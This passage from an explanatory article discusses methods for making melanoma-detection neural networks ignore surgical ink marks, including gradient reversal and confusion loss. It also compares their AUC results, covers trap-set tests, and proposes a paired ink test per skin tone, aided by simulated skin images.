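where *L*(diagnosis) and *L*(ink) are the errors of the two heads, *H* is the uncertainty of the ink head's answer, and μ and λ set the strength of the correction. The minus sign before *L*(ink) means that the shared layers benefit when the ink head makes mistakes. In practice, the training program reverses the sign of the ink head's correction before passing it back to the shared layers, a step called gradient reversal. The *H* term matters because a head that is always wrong still gives away the answer to anyone who turns it round. A head that is unsure gives away nothing.

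Turning a Blind Eye, the other method, aims directly at uncertainty. It alternates between two steps. In one, the ink head learns to detect ink. In the other, the network learns the diagnosis while also reducing a "confusion loss". If the ink head gives a probability *p* that ink is present, this loss is

−½ ln *p* − ½ ln(1 − *p*).

The confusion loss is lowest, at 0.69, when *p* is 0.5 and the head's prediction is no better than a guess. It rises to 1.20 when *p* is 0.9 or 0.1, and to 2.31 when *p* is 0.99 or 0.01, so training does not reward the shared layers for making the head confidently wrong. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also tested a hybrid that combines this loss with gradient reversal.

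They trained each version six times from different random starting points. The table gives each version's average AUC, with the standard deviation for marked pictures. It also gives roughly how many of the 2,461 nevus-melanoma pairs each version would rank wrongly when both lesions are marked.

| Network | AUC, unmarked | AUC, marked | Marked pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.990 | 0.902 ± 0.013 | 241 |
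| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 ± 0.023 | 106 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 ± 0.019 | 204 |
| Hybrid | 0.998 | 0.949 ± 0.022 | 126 |

Learning Not to Learn did best on marked pictures and more than halved the ranking errors. Its lead over the hybrid is smaller than the variation between training runs, so a repeat could easily reverse their order. The gain from Turning a Blind Eye is too small to be sure of. None of the methods removed the effect of ink completely, since even the best network ranked marked pictures less accurately than unmarked ones.

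Of the three methods, Learning Not to Learn worked best for ink but worst for rulers. When Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei induced a similar fault with rulers, the uncorrected model had an AUC of 0.831 on pictures with a ruler. Learning Not to Learn raised it to 0.874, Turning a Blind Eye to 0.938 and the hybrid to 0.958. A developer would therefore have to test each method on each artifact.

An AUC of 0.957 also does not show how many false alarms a classifier raises. Moleanalyzer-Pro had a high AUC but classified more than half of the marked nevi as melanoma. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei chose AUC because benign lesions far outnumber melanomas in their test sets, which makes accuracy misleading. Specificity at a fixed threshold would also have avoided that problem, and it would have measured the false alarms that the Heidelberg group found.

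In their main comparison, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also compare the corrected networks with the deliberately skewed one, not with a network trained on the original ISIC pictures. Putting the deleted nevi back might have worked as well as unlearning, with less effort. Both remedies require someone to label the ink in every training picture, although they point out that people without medical training can usually do this quickly.

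Unlearning could in principle correct a network whether it had learned to associate ink with melanoma or mistook ink for pigment, because ink cannot change the score if the features hold no trace of it. But the ink head learns only from the inks in the training pictures, so a green line or an unusual pen might still affect the features. A network that discards everything violet could also become worse at recognising a blue-grey veil. The AUC on unmarked pictures did not fall, which is reassuring, but the Heidelberg melanomas were easy to classify, so a modest loss would not have shown.

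### One correction or seven?

Two years earlier, Bissoto and colleagues had tried Learning Not to Learn with seven extra heads at once, one for each kind of artifact they had labelled. They concluded that such methods were not ready.

They tested the result on what they call trap sets, in which each artifact's link with malignancy is exaggerated in the training pictures and reversed in the test pictures. A network that relies on the artifacts will do badly on such a test. This is useful because an ordinary test can give a network a lower score after a successful correction. If ink predicts melanoma in both the training and test pictures, ignoring it lowers the network's AUC.

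With a small network, ResNet18, the AUC on the trap test was 0.447, which is worse than guessing. Unlearning raised it only to 0.514, while replacing the skin around the lesion with an average background gave 0.624. Bissoto and colleagues also tried a larger training collection of 25,331 pictures, with artifact labels from their own detectors, and more powerful artifact heads, but neither change helped.

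Unlearning helped somewhat on pictures from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, which was not used in training. It raised ResNet18's AUC from 0.722 to 0.760 on the dermoscopic pictures and from 0.658 to 0.682 on ordinary close-ups of the same kinds of lesion.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei reply that Bissoto and colleagues never tested the seven heads one at a time. One head might have harmed the whole network, or several might have interfered with one another. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's own results give this some support. When they used unlearning to make networks less dependent on the type of camera, a single head for the camera was the best configuration overall, and adding a head for ink or rulers generally did not improve on it.

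The two experiments differ in their test images as well as in the number of heads. Every lesion in the marked Heidelberg pictures has ink, so the ink favors neither nevi nor melanomas. In a trap set, the artifacts point to the wrong diagnosis. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei could make their test harder without new photographs by comparing the marked nevi with the unmarked melanomas. If a network with a single ink head still ranked those pairs well, the seven heads would be the more likely explanation for the earlier failure. Until someone runs this test, unlearning is a promising way to reduce the effect of ink, but it does not justify letting doctors mark the skin before they photograph a lesion.

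### A paired ink test

Whatever remedy a developer chooses, the finished product needs a test in which only the ink changes. The test could follow the Heidelberg experiment, with a few additions to make it more informative.

1. Fix the version of the program and the threshold before looking at any results.
2. Recruit patients whose lesions are not in the training data. Include odd-looking moles as well as plain ones, and every skin tone for which the company sells the product.
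3. Photograph each lesion twice without ink, lifting the lens in between. The difference between these two scores is the ordinary variation.
4. Draw beside the lesion with a surgical pen and photograph it again. For lesions that a surgeon is about to remove, do this just before the operation, so that the melanomas also have real ink.
5. Paint marks of other colours and shapes onto copies of the first photograph, including strokes in the colour of the surrounding skin as a control.
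6. Score all the pictures. Report how far each lesion's score moved, how many lesions crossed the threshold in each direction, and the sensitivity and specificity with and without ink.
7. Give the results separately for each skin tone.

The fourth step avoids the main weakness of the Heidelberg melanomas, which is that their ink was digital. It requires more patients, because nobody knows at the time which lesions are melanomas. If 16% of the suspicious lesions turn out to be melanomas, as in Marchetti and colleagues' study, a test with 100 melanomas would need about 625 suspicious lesions.

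If none of *n* nevi becomes a false alarm when someone adds ink, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A test of 60 nevi with no new false alarms would support a claim that ink turns at most 5% of nevi into false alarms. Such a perfect result is realistic only with digital ink on the same photograph, because taking a second photograph changes some verdicts even without ink. For real ink, the developer should compare the number of new false alarms after marking with the number that appear between the two unmarked photographs.

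The test needs sixty nevi for each skin tone, because violet stands out less on darker skin and a good average could hide a bad result in one group. The purple dots in Janizek and colleagues' experiment also affected a model differently on light and dark skin once its prompt included examples. Daneshjou and colleagues ask developers to report accuracy by both demographic group and image artifact where possible, and to explain how they assessed skin tone. They warn that the common Fitzpatrick scale does not capture the full range of human skin. FotoFinder limits its product to Fitzpatrick types I to III, so a test within those limits would need about 180 nevi. Extending its use to darker skin would require more than an ink test, because the company has not assessed the algorithm's accuracy on such skin.

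A clinic can run a much smaller version of the Heidelberg test on the program it already owns by photographing ten harmless moles before and after someone draws beside them. In Heidelberg, at least 41 of the 90 nevi that the program had cleared became false alarms with ink. If a clinic's program had the same fault, the chance that ten moles it had cleared would all stay below the threshold after marking would be about 1 in 440. Ten moles are therefore enough to reveal a fault as large as the one in 2018, but not to rule out a smaller one, because no false alarms among ten moles is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. The clinic should repeat the check after each software update and keep the marked scores out of patients' records.

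### Synthetic skin as an aid

Developers can extend a paired test with artificial pictures, which are easy to vary. Katsch and colleagues' templates already include ink markings extracted by hand from real dermoscopic pictures. *OASIS*, by Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, describes a newer, open-source tool that simulates the whole scene, which researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration presented in 2026. It models a patch of skin 20 mm square, with layers, blood vessels, hair and a growing lesion, and then calculates how light would reflect from it.

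The simulator can render the same patch with and without a ruler, a calibration chart, a dark frame, extra hair or prominent blood vessels. Because it places rulers and charts in the scene before calculating the light, they blend in more naturally than an object pasted onto a finished picture. It also maps the pixels that each artifact covers. Ink is not among the five artifacts, but the simulator can already add coloured objects to the scene, so adding a thin violet layer on the skin looks feasible.

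Its main advantage for an ink test would be control over skin tone. A developer could render the same lesion and violet line on skin with many different amounts of melanin, which is impossible with real patients. Each picture takes about two minutes on a graphics processor, so 360 pairs, each with one inked and one clean picture, would take about 24 hours.

Sizikova and colleagues used the synthetic pictures to help train programs that trace a lesion's border, then tested them on pictures of real patients. They decided against testing diagnosis because a synthetic lesion has no biopsy result, and their lesions do not represent particular diseases. The synthetic pictures therefore cannot be used to measure sensitivity or specificity. A paired ink test could still measure how much ink changes a classifier's score, since that requires no diagnosis. However, a classifier may respond to ink differently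 when the lesion beside it looks unlike anything in its training data.

They also used the simulated pairs to teach an image editor to add artifacts to photographs of real patients. Before this training, the editor could not produce convincing examples. If the editor learned to add ink, a developer could use it on photographs of lesions with known diagnoses, then subtract the original picture from the edited one to confirm that the lesion's pixels had not changed. The developer would still need to check the editor's results against real ink on some of the same lesions, as the Heidelberg group did with Photoshop on 20 nevi.
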